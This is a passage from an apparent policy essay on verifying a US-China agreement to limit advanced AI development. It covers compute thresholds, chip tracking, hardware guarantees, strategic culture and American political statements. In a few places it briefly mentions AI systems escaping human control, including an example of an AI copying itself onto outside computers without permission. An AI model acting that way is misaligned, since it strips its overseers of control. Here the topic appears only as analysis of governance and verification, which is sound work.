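Vaynman later worked with Tristan Volpe on why some technologies are harder to control than others. According to Katzke and Futerman's summary of this work, the difficulty depends on how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones (distinguishability) and how widely the economy and armed forces use the technology (integration). Inspectors have to look harder if the uses look alike, and they will come across many secrets unrelated to the agreement if the technology is widely used.

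| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian uses? | Widely integrated? | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles, 1970s | Yes | No | Limits, which each side checked by satellite |
| Large warships, 1920s and 1930s | Yes | Yes | Limits without inspectors |
| Nuclear material | No | No | Peaceful use under international inspection |
| Anti-satellite weapons, from the 1970s | No | Yes | Nothing, after three rounds of talks |

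Nuclear inspections are intrusive, but inspecting a power station reveals little about a country's tanks. Satellites are harder to check because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it might also be able to disable it, and because close inspection would have shown each superpower how the other's armed forces used space.

AI in general resembles the satellites. Katzke and Futerman accept this and think arms control for all AI is unlikely to succeed, but they argue that a ban on superintelligence projects would pass both tests. Such a project would need the largest data centres, which are visible from space, and no hospital or army would depend on it until it succeeded. A state could also keep its biggest training sites apart from the computers that run AI for its armed forces, so that inspectors at the training sites would learn little about the military systems.

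The argument from size is a good one for now, but Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it. Even now, the size of a data centre doesn't show what its owner is building. A company can train a commercial model there, start on a much more capable successor with the same chips and staff, and rent out whatever capacity is left, and these activities all look the same from orbit.

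A limit on training compute partly avoids this problem, because inspectors would need to check only the size of a training run, not its purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, when governments could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles. Nobody would then have had to distinguish army lorries from civilian ones, but businesses would have had to go back to horse-drawn transport. A compute limit would do much less economic harm, but it would still apply to a medical model above the threshold.

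The claim about integration is weaker. General-purpose models are already part of national economies, even if superintelligence is not, and armed forces are adopting them too. An inspector would have to examine a great deal of permitted work to rule out a forbidden project. Keeping military work on separate sites would help, but this is easier to arrange for data centres not yet built than for those already running.

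Private companies own most of the buildings, which helps. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian sites with no role in defence. They point out that the nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none at military bases. But the more an army relies on commercial AI, the less inspecting only civilian sites protects its secrets.

### Six layers of checking

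In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not been peer reviewed, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how states might check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, meaning the use of thousands of AI chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state's declared work is what the state claims, and that the state is not also doing undeclared work. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent "layers" of checking, each of which could eventually give meaningful evidence by itself.

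| Layer | What it would observe | Who has to grant access | Secrets at stake | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A record of what each chip has run | Chip makers and data-centre owners | Models, data, code and chip designs | Commercial versions exist, but there are unsolved problems and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Data-centre owners | Models, data and code | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
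| Analog sensors, such as power meters | How much computing a site does, checked against its declared work | Data-centre owners | Code and data in any work that inspectors repeat | Needs research, sensors and computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know | Governments, which would have to protect the staff | Whatever staff reveal | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
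| Interviews | What staff say, and whether their accounts agree | Governments and employers | Whatever staff reveal | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Whatever agencies can collect | Nobody | Potentially anything | Already in use; effectiveness unclear |

The sensor layer shows how inspectors might check secret work without taking it away. A data centre keeps a record of every job its chips perform. Inspectors pick some of the jobs and repeat parts of them on a small set of computers that both countries trust not to leak anything. If the results match, those entries in the record are probably accurate. The power meters give a separate estimate of how much computing the whole site did, and the declared jobs have to add up to that total. Neither the trusted computers nor reliable ways of spotting a record designed to mislead existed when Baker and colleagues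 wrote.

Whistleblowing and interviews could expose a large secret project without new technology, because the project has to employ people who could talk about it. How well this works depends on how many people the government needs and how loyal or frightened they are. An engineer in Shanghai who reported a state project to foreigners would take a bigger risk than one in San Francisco, so the same whistleblowing and interview programme might reveal more about the United States than about China.

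Baker and colleagues could outline a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but they warn that states could probably get round the verification layers that rely on chips and devices until much more research is done. The layers may also be less independent than they look, because five of the six depend in some way on the same government's cooperation. If that government stopped cooperating, its rivals would have to rely on spies, though its refusal would itself be some evidence.

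### Finding the chips

Even an honest record from one data centre can't show whether there are chips in another, undeclared one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on finding secret data centres. The simplest method is to send inspectors to data centres to count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. Inspectors could start immediately if governments let them in. They would see a site's hardware and layout but wouldn't need to read any code.

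A more discreet method would check roughly where each chip is. Servers in known places would send the chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby. Inspectors would not need to enter the building. But each chip would need a secret digital key to identify itself, and the method fails if anyone can extract that key, so it probably won't be reliable until chips are better protected against tampering.

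Tracking chips is feasible because so few companies make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts one to three companies at many steps of the supply chain. By comparison, each dual-use good on the international nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes that only countries that accept inspections should be allowed to import the most advanced chips. That would give countries that depend on imports a strong reason to accept inspections, but the incentive would be weak for a country that could make its own chips, as China hopes to.

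### Chips that report or limit their own use

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a second processor that would sit beside an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. It could compare the chip's memory with the job the owner declared and report to inspectors only whether the two matched. It could also block forbidden actions, such as connecting the chip to too many others. If inspectors learned only the answer to their question, this would come close to the case in Coe and Vaynman's model where monitoring involves no trade-off.

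Much of the difficulty then lies in trusting the device, because each country would suspect the other of building a weakness into it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention long-standing speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If that failed, each could supply a processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. They think using two processors might raise the extra cost from about 5 percent to 10 percent.

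The factories would also need monitoring, for which Aarne and Petrie propose cameras, staff from each bloc and detailed tests on a random sample of perhaps one device in a thousand. If a factory produced 1,000 compromised devices, the chance that at least one would be sampled is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. For 5,000 devices it is over 99 percent, but for 100 it is less than 10 percent. This sampling would therefore work well against a breach that needed thousands of compromised chips but poorly against one that needed only a few, such as the theft of a finished model.

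A device that can stop a chip is more worrying than one that only reports on it. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might use a hidden flaw in the licensing system to restrict the other's chips. A country that accepted such a device might keep all its secrets but still give its rival a way to shut down its economy. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would reduce that danger if the approval system were secure.

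In 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. Making a device that both Washington and Beijing would trust could take much longer. Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial designs to be too weak for this purpose, because chip companies rush products out and their customers can't judge the security.

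### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody in either country may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. (Belfield describes this as the usual threshold for extra scrutiny in 2024, and it is only an illustration here.) If a typical AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip would take about 69 million hours to reach the limit, and a data centre with 100,000 chips would take 29 days. Inspectors might check compliance as follows.

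1. Each government declares its AI chips and data centres. Inspectors count the chips and install cameras.
2. The two sides agree which sites are too small to matter. A site with 5,000 chips would take 19 months to reach the limit by itself, but 20 such sites working together would take 29 days, so even fairly small sites may need watching.
3. Data centres record their jobs, and inspectors check the records with sensors, repeated samples or devices attached to the chips.
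4. Inspectors add up the chip-hours that they could not verify. If too few are left over for a forbidden training run, the declared sites have complied.
5. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and the sales records of chip makers provide evidence about undeclared chips.

Step 4 is demanding. A country with ten data centres of 100,000 chips each would have 2.16 billion chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors verified 90 percent of them, the 216 million unverified chip-hours would be enough for three forbidden runs, provided the sites could pool them. Inspectors would have to verify almost 97 percent to rule out even one run, or more than 99 percent over a full year.

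If one of the ten sites belongs to the armed forces, the country has to trade secrecy against verification. Foreign inspectors would learn something about a military data centre if they were allowed in. If the armed forces refuse to admit them, that site alone leaves 216 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for three training runs, even if the other nine sites have perfect records.

Inspectors may be able to check a data centre without looking at its work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing the chips into small groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Engineers could probably set this up with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need to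 examine and monitor the connections, but they would not need access to any code. In Coe and Vaynman's terms this is very attractive, because it exposes so little. However, it would also prevent large training runs that the agreement allowed, so the method suits data centres that only run finished models.

### What a compute limit would miss

The danger from an AI system depends on its capabilities, which training compute indicates only roughly. If better algorithms let developers get the same capability from half the compute, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow a model as capable as one that used to take 2×10²⁶ FLOP to train. The two governments would have to halve the limit to keep the same cap on capability. The inspectors in the example would then have to verify more than 98 percent of chip-hours every 90 days, and more than 99 percent if the limit were halved again.

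Each cut would also bring smaller sites and more ordinary businesses under inspection, just to keep the same limit on capability. This is a serious problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument that superintelligence projects are easier to control than other AI because they are so large. As algorithms improve, these projects would shrink and come to resemble the general AI that Katzke and Futerman think arms control cannot cover.

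Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or give it more computing time for each question. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that future agreements may need to cover both. Checking how people use a finished model is harder than checking how a company trained it, because inspectors would have to know about every copy.

Governments could test AI models directly instead of measuring compute. A secure area on the chip would run only software that both sides had approved, so testers could examine a model without copying it, and the developer could not secretly substitute a different one. Some AI chips already have such an area, but it may not withstand an attack by a capable state. The tests are also immature, and passing one doesn't show that a model is safe. Testing would come too late for a moratorium, because a model has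 to exist before it can be tested.

States could also prohibit actions, such as attacking another country's nuclear command systems, rather than the technology itself. They could then watch for the effects of a breach without inspecting anyone's data centres, which protects their secrets well. But they would learn of the breach only after the damage. A government might accept that delay for a cyberattack on a power station, but it makes no sense for superintelligence if a single loss of control might be irreversible.

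### How much has anyone tried?

When Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025, many of the technologies in their six layers did not exist or had never faced a serious attempt to defeat them. They called for pilot programmes, perhaps between AI companies and government safety institutes, and for teams of experts to try to break each proposal. Some parts were further along. Chip makers already sold security features to commercial customers, for instance, and ARIA, a British government research agency, had commissioned Aarne and Petrie's work on flexHEG.

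In their outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research examined only the week that OpenAI had asked them to examine. A treaty inspector would need enough access to choose the dates and might work for a hostile government, so the company would have much more reason to worry about what else the inspector saw.

Katzke and Futerman think that political will is a bigger obstacle than technology, but each can partly make up for a lack of the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* stresses that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so two governments that were frightened enough of AI could send inspectors into each other's data centres without waiting for better chips. This would expose far more than a mature flexHEG would, so their fear of AI would have to outweigh a greater fear of what the inspectors might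 learn. Research done now would make an agreement possible between less frightened governments, but most of it would take years.

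## How do political values and strategic cultures affect what states will accept?

Two governments might fear AI equally and have the same tools for checking each other, yet one might accept foreign inspectors for the sake of safety while the other suspects them of spying. According to the fourth premise, rivals can prefer common restraint despite such differences. Even if that is true, the differences could affect how much proof each side wants and which promises it believes.

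### From Soviet doctrine to Chinese classics

In the 1970s American planners were interested in limited nuclear war, in which each side would use a few weapons and spare certain targets, hoping to stop before they destroyed each other. This depended on the enemy recognising the limits and keeping to them. In a study for RAND, *The Soviet Strategic Culture*, Snyder (1977) argued that the American doctrine conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs, so Soviet leaders might not keep to such limits. He used "strategic culture" to mean the ideas, emotional reactions and habits that a country's nuclear strategists pick up from one another. Later writers extended the term to the use of force in general.

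Snyder warned that the evidence about Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, and that even deep beliefs could change slowly as technology changed. He added that in a crisis, the temptations of the moment might matter more than doctrine.

AI could produce similar misunderstandings. If an American company stopped a large training run and the US government presented this as a gesture of restraint, Chinese officials might suspect a technical problem or a trick.

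Chinese leaders have long described their country's tradition as uniquely peaceful. *Cultural Realism* (Johnston 2020, first published in 1995) tested this idea on the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), which often fought the Mongols. Johnston examined whether China's ancient military texts agreed on a ranking of strategies, such as attack, defence and accommodation, whether Ming officials' advice followed the same ranking, and whether the dynasty's actions matched that advice. The texts shared a ranking that favoured force whenever force was likely to work. Johnston concluded that countries may differ less in strategic culture than most people who use the term suppose.

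Others have reached similar conclusions about China's past but disagree about the cause. Wang (2011), in *Harmony and war*, argues that Song and Ming governments based decisions on their military power relative to their opponents, and that Confucian pacifism did not influence them. Stevens (2026), in *Sunzi, the Military Classics, and the Chinese way of war by punishment*, gives the classics more weight. He finds that both the classics and China's behaviour under the Communist Party show a preference for a surprise first blow with overwhelming force, followed by withdrawal once the enemy has learned its lesson. He thinks readers who see Sunzi's *Art of War* as mainly about winning without fighting have made too much of one sentence, since most of the book is about how to fight cleverly.

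But Stevens accepts that decision-making under Xi Jinping is too closed for anyone to show that today's leaders draw on these texts. If Wang is right, Sunzi is a poor guide to how Beijing would treat an AI agreement anyway, and analysts would learn more by comparing how many AI chips each side has.

### Can anyone test the idea?

The British-American strategist Colin Gray thought Johnston had misunderstood the subject. *Strategic culture as context* (Gray 1999) counts behaviour, as well as ideas, as part of culture. Johnston objects that no behaviour could then contradict a claim about culture. For example, an analyst who says that American strategic culture is hostile to foreign inspectors can use that claim to explain why Washington refuses an inspection. When Washington lets Soviet inspectors live outside a factory in Utah, the same analyst can say that it did so in a typically American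 way.

Johnston therefore limits his definition of culture to ideas, so that he can check whether they predict what governments do. In his slides for a 2023 talk, *Caveat Emptor*, he reduces a strategic culture to a community's answers to three questions: how common conflict is, how far one side's gain is the other's loss, and how well violence works. A community whose answers were at the high end of all three would see little point in negotiating about AI. He insists on testing culture against other explanations, because a culture can exist without affecting decisions, and domestic opposition, a leader's personality or an adversary's actions may matter more.

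Gray replies that a scholar who separates ideas from behaviour is like a doctor who treats body and mind as entirely separable. Strategists have absorbed a culture, so everything they do will reflect it to some degree. Britain, for instance, traditionally relied on its navy but raised a huge army to fight in Europe from 1914 to 1918. Gray says culture can't explain why Britain made that choice, but can explain why the role felt so strange to the British. He concedes that his early work sometimes came close to circular reasoning. He also thinks governments need more help understanding what a rival's behaviour means than predicting it.

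Johnston's approach is more useful than Gray's for working out whether China would sign a limit on training compute, because Gray's makes no prediction. But Gray's question becomes important once an agreement is in force. If a host country keeps inspectors out of a building, they have to judge whether it is hiding chips or protecting something else. American officials had to make a similar judgment about Saddam Hussein and got it wrong.

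Gray also says that if strategic culture could change substantially within a decade, it would not deserve the name. The Soviet Union had rejected intrusive inspections, but it accepted American inspectors at Votkinsk within a few years of Gorbachev taking power. Either that refusal was never part of Soviet strategic culture, or culture restricts leaders less than Gray suggests. NSI's *Strategic Culture* (2023), a review of the research, still treats the relationship between culture and behaviour as unsettled.

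### What five governments have accepted

Johnston warns against "maximum difference imaging", the assumption that foreigners must think in the opposite way to oneself. He considers Americans and Chinese especially prone to it. Many Americans believe that the Chinese excel at deception and long-term planning, while many Chinese see Americans as bent on domination and themselves as naturally peaceful. He recommends against naming strategic cultures after countries, because one country may contain several and the dominant one may change. It is easier to establish which agreements a government has signed, refused or abandoned than to identify its strategic culture.

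The United States has often demanded more inspection of others than it would accept itself. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide ban that took effect in 1997, lets the president refuse inspections on national security grounds. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect the secrets of American biotechnology companies. AI companies would probably raise the same objection. A treaty also needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999. Gray thought the United States still had a powerful impulse to act alone, even after 50 years in NATO.

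American governments have relied on a technological lead since the Cold War, when they used better weapons to offset larger Soviet forces. Americans disagree about what kind of lead they need in AI. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended funding a project like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but Katzke and Futerman thought at the time that most American politicians still wanted a general technological advantage over China.

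China admits international inspectors to its chemical plants, but it has been wary of inspections that a rival could start. During the test-ban negotiations in the 1990s, it tried to make on-site inspections hard to trigger and objected to other countries using intelligence reports to demand them. Its officials have long argued that a country with a small nuclear arsenal is safer if its rivals don't know exactly what it has. They could make the same argument about AI, since China has a sixteenth of America's AI computing power.

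Katzke and Futerman report that Chinese strategists value "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on powers remaining vulnerable to each other even if their forces are unequal. An American superintelligence would threaten that stability, so a ban on superintelligence could appeal to these strategists even though they dislike inspections.

Stevens ranks the core interests that China's armed forces protect, with regime security first, then sovereignty, then economic and technological development. He traces this order partly to an old fear that disorder at home invites attack from abroad. The 1989 Tiananmen protests strengthened that fear, because they nearly brought down the Communist Party and Deng Xiaoping thought the United States had encouraged them. Chinese officials who had no objection to a compute limit might therefore be alarmed if inspectors wanted to interview engineers in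 private.

Those officials would react differently. Johnston describes a militaristic strand of Chinese thinking in which conflict is everywhere and foreign ideas contaminate. Someone who held this view might see any inspector as a foreign agent. People in a second strand recognise some shared interests and use both force and institutions to defend sovereignty, so they might bargain over inspectors as the superpowers did. People in a third, liberal internationalist strand believe that institutions can regulate conflict and that development can benefit everyone. They would find an AI agreement easiest to support.

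Russian leaders have valued arms treaties partly for treating their country as America's equal. Moscow was still demanding legally binding guarantees from Washington and NATO in December 2021, two months before it invaded Ukraine. But a 2020 constitutional amendment lets Russia disregard international bodies' rulings that conflict with its constitution, and in 2023 Russia revoked its ratification of the nuclear test ban. President Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He added that Russia would share its technology and that nobody should have a monopoly, which a country that is behind in AI has good reason to oppose.

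The European Union is used to binding law and outside inspectors. Euratom, its nuclear agency, has checked civilian nuclear material in member states for more than 60 years. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on companies whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. However, the act exempts military and national security uses, which member states keep under their own control. Members disagree about how strict the rules should be. France, Germany and Italy tried to weaken the rules for general-purpose models in 2023, when French and German companies were hoping to build such models.

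India objects most strongly to unequal treaties. It never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which accepts five countries as nuclear powers and forbids everyone else to build nuclear weapons. Jaswant Singh, soon to be foreign minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in 1998. But India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the same rules for all members. It declared a stockpile it had previously denied having, and destroyed it under inspection by 2009. In 2008 it also agreed to open its civilian reactors, but not its military ones, to inspectors in return for access to nuclear trade. That deal almost brought down the Indian government, because left-wing parties thought it would tie the country to the United States.

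All these governments, including every EU member, have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and accept inspections of their chemical industries. This is good evidence that states with different strategic cultures can accept common checks on a civilian industry. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, since most armies had little use for chemical weapons by the 1990s. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but no member has ever done so. Britain did not use this power even after it accused Russia of a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denies.

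### How hostility changes the threshold

A government that dislikes its rival's political system has more to fear if the rival wins a race. In the earlier illustration with risks of 30 and 40 percent, a state that valued its rival's safe victory at 0.2 and common restraint at 1 had to be about 70 percent confident that its rival would hold back before it would do the same.

Now suppose the state values the rival's victory at 0.6, perhaps because it expects to keep its independence and way of life. Holding back while the rival races is then worth 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 instead of 0.14, and racing together is worth 0.555 instead of 0.435. The state still loses 0.125 by racing when its rival holds back, but it now loses only 0.135 by holding back when its rival races. The confidence it needs that the rival will hold back therefore falls to 0.135 / (0.125 + 0.135), or about 52 percent.

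| Value of the rival's safe victory | Confidence needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (worse than catastrophe) | 82% |
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 75% |
| 0.2 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 52% |
| 0.9 (almost as good as common restraint) | 11% |

Hostility makes a state demand more assurance, but as with the "Better dead than Red" government, it doesn't make an agreement irrational.

A government may also want to win for ideological reasons. If it believed its victory would spread liberty, or socialism, across the world, it might value that victory at 1.5 instead of 1.25. Racing alone would then be worth 1.05, and even perfect verification would not persuade it to stop. A negotiator therefore needs to know whether the other side fears losing or has a mission that requires winning, because assurance can help only with the fear.

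### Different risks and different promises

Political values also affect which uses of AI a government considers dangerous. China's 2023 rules for generative AI forbid content that encourages overthrowing the state, and its government would consider a chatbot that discussed Tiananmen freely a hazard. Many Americans and Europeans would instead worry about a system that let officials monitor everyone's conversations. The United States would reject a treaty clause against AI that "threatens social stability", and China would reject one against AI surveillance.

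A short list of specific dangers would suit an international agreement better than a general code of AI ethics. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposes compulsory testing for the most powerful models in the United States. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other risks grow faster. The proposal concerns American law, but liberal and communist governments alike could worry about any of these dangers.

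Even when two governments worry about the same thing, one may have more trouble believing the other's promise. Journalists, courts and angry employees can expose a secret project in an open country, but they have less freedom to do so in a closed one. Suppose a government is 50 percent confident that its rival is complying, and that a secret project would have a 60 percent chance of leaking within a year in an open country and a 20 percent chance in a closed one. After a year without a leak, the government should be 71 percent confident in an open rival but only 56 percent confident in a closed one.

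If a government needs to be 70 percent confident that its rival has no secret project, the absence of leaks is just enough when the rival is an open country but not when it is a closed one. To make up the difference, inspections of the closed country would have to catch at least 47 percent of the secret projects that did not leak, ignoring false alarms. So if two rivals accept identical inspections, the closed country may still know more about the open one than it reveals about itself. It could fix this by accepting more inspections than it conducts, but a government that puts regime security first would find that particularly hard.

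Open countries have a different problem with promises because their governments change. The United States left the ABM and INF treaties without much punishment from voters, and a Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether the United States would keep to an agreement after its next election. James Fearon argued in 1994 that democratic leaders can make more credible threats because voters punish those who back down in public, but the treaty withdrawals suggest that voters may not hold leaders to promises in the same way.

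Closed political systems don't always carry out their leaders' promises either. Vuori's *Chinese Macrosecuritization* uses the term "fragmented authoritarianism" for a country where leaders set the political line but bureaucracies can work against it for their own reasons. Xi might therefore make a sincere promise that some ministries, provinces or companies don't follow.

### Must democracies win first?

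Some people believe that democracies should secure a lead in AI before agreeing to limits with anyone. Dario Amodei made this case in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to the Daily Maverick (2024), he insisted that AI's promise would not be fulfilled unless constitutional democracies prevailed. He proposed an "entente" in which democracies would secure their supply of chips, keep the best chips from their adversaries and build military superiority. They would then offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that joined them, until the remaining rivals saw no point in holding out. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed.

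Leopold Aschenbrenner also feared that an AI-armed dictatorship might never end. Dictators eventually die, and soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot protesters, but machines that follow every order could keep a regime in power indefinitely. On this view, a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction, and a treaty that left the rival's programme intact might only postpone that victory. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that a lead in AI would also let democracies write the rules.

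Amodei still holds much of this position. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the international cooperation in his June 2026 essay as mainly an alliance of like-minded democracies that would use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies. His company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers and could gain commercially from the controls he recommends, which is a reason to examine his argument carefully but doesn't refute it.

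One reply, from Katzke and Futerman, is that a superintelligence under control could still destroy liberty in the country that built it. In the earlier calculation, a government that valued its own victory at 1.5 preferred racing alone (1.05) to common restraint (1). If there is even a 6 percent chance that victory leads to tyranny at home, and the government considers that as bad as a rival's victory (0.2), the value of racing alone falls slightly below 1. At 25 percent, it falls to 0.82. The government would then prefer a reliable agreement, unless its leaders expected to be the tyrants.

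Amodei warns that an army of drones might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse, and he wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons. Good safeguards would make the democracies-first strategy much easier to defend. But he writes that recent government action on AI is at least a year behind the technology, so a democracy that won a fast race might not have the safeguards ready in time.

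Other critics think the strategy would fail to achieve its own goals. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, argues that Amodei ignores the security dilemma. If Beijing expected to end up permanently in the Soviet Union's position of 1991, it would have every reason to race. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark argues that the strategy would harm American security whatever one's political or ethical preferences, because he expects AGI to escape control no matter who builds it.

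The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how likely a careful leader is to keep control of its AI. If the risk of losing control is very small, living under a rival's superintelligence may be the greater danger, which would make a lead worth having. If the risk is 30 percent, a democracy needs extraordinary confidence in its own institutions before racing becomes the better way to protect liberty.

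### Agreement without shared reasons

People who disagree about fundamental values often accept the same rules. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls described an "overlapping consensus", in which citizens with different religions and philosophies each find reasons in their own beliefs to support the same political principles. For example, a Catholic might support freedom of worship because faith has to be voluntary, and an atheist because the state should not judge religion.

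Rawls contrasted this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it is advantageous. His example was a treaty between two states with conflicting aims, each ready to pursue its aims at the other's expense if conditions changed. An AI agreement based only on minimal interests would be a *modus vivendi*. It would need verification for as long as it lasted, and a change in the balance of power could end it. Rawls thought that such a truce could slowly turn into something firmer, as religious toleration did in Europe after long wars between Catholics and Protestants. But that took generations, and an AI agreement might have to rely on interests alone for its first few years.

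A treaty requires less agreement than a constitution. In 1995 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "incompletely theorised agreements" for cases where people agree on a result without agreeing on why it is right. Judges often do this, as do voters who want to protect an endangered species, some for its beauty and others because they believe God made it. Similarly, the French philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that the people who prepared the Universal Declaration of Human Rights after the Second World War could agree on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

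An agreement that states accept for different reasons works well until a case comes up that they did not foresee. Suppose two governments ban AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, one because it considers AI unreliable and the other because it wants the head of state to keep personal command. If AI later becomes more reliable than any human adviser, the first government may want to relax the ban, but the second will not. Such an agreement therefore needs a way to settle new questions, for example a joint commission like the one that handled complaints under the ABM Treaty.

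Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and colleagues applied similar ideas to AI in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They argued that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings damage trust between East Asia and the West, compared with real disagreements about values. Western reports on China's social credit system, for instance, often wrongly claimed that it gave every citizen a single score. They also argued that countries can cooperate on some areas of AI without common standards for all of them, and can agree on practical measures while disagreeing about principles. Their proposals included translating important documents and exchanging researchers. Zeng Yi, a co-author, took part in the Capitol discussion six years later.

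Better translation could prevent some mistakes in a treaty, though it would not have prevented the dispute over American chip exports, in which both governments understand each other quite well. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). Vuori gives examples of how widely officials use it, including "existential security issues" and "developmental security issues". Chinese speakers can usually tell from context which is meant, but "AI *anquan*" could refer to either.

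Distinctions made in English can be lost in Chinese translation. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 to show that it would concentrate on crime and national security. Chinese can use the same word for "safety" and "security", so a translator could give both names identically and Chinese readers would not see the change.

If the United States and China promised to cooperate on "AI safety", the Chinese text might appear to cover political security as well, because Chinese uses the same word for safety and security. American negotiators might later find that they had agreed, in Chinese, to help suppress material that the Communist Party considers subversive. The two governments could avoid this by describing specific events instead. For example, they could promise to report any AI system that copies itself onto outside computers without permission, and nobody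 would have to decide whether that was a safety or security issue. Loss of control is harder to define this way, because it means that an AI acts against people's intentions, and the two governments may disagree about whose intentions count.

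## Do governments believe in the danger, and who decides at home?

The fifth premise is that governments believe some AI development endangers them and that they can win domestic approval for an agreement. Either part can be false while the other is true. A president who feared superintelligence might be unable to get a treaty through the Senate, or the president might not share voters' fear of it.

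### What American leaders say

In September 2026 President Trump spoke by speakerphone to Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that Trump said robots would not be taking over and "The whole thing is a hoax". On September 14 he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). On September 26, as Xi Jinping returned home from a summit in Washington, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also reports him saying that the country led China by at least a year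 and that he was "not looking to open it up".

Trump sounded different on November 6, three days after his party lost both houses of Congress. "I don't mind guardrails," he told an interviewer, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He did not make clear what level of safeguards he had in mind, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. In the same interview he said that the danger was much less real than people in the industry claimed, and that the Justice Department was already managing it. As evidence, he said officials had warned the head of a big AI company to prepare for prison and kiss his wife goodnight, and that the man then changed his ways. Nobody has publicly confirmed the story, according to SMARTmania's *„Dejte manželce pusu na dobrou noc“*, a Czech report on the interview.

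These remarks are more consistent than they first seem, because Trump appears to believe in a danger from people who misuse AI or run AI companies badly, which prosecutors can deal with, but not in a danger from machines that escape human control. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". A leader with this view could easily support an incident channel but would have little reason to stop anyone from training models.

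Trump would accept guardrails only if China does not get ahead. He says China has no guardrails, but it has regulated generative AI since 2023, although those rules are largely about content. Taken at his word, he objects to rules that bind only Americans, so a limit on both countries should suit him better. But Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) reports that he told the APEC leaders he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", which rules out the only kind of rule that could also bind China.

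American policy documents show somewhat more concern than the president does. An executive order of December 2025 made it national policy to "sustain and enhance the United States' global AI dominance" with as little regulation as possible, and tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Preemption Executive Order* doubted that this attempt would succeed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also aimed at dominance, but it told agencies to test frontier models for national security risks and to fund research on controlling AI. Some American officials must therefore study a danger that the president calls a hoax. Their findings might persuade him or a successor, but don't commit him to anything.

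### What Chinese leaders say

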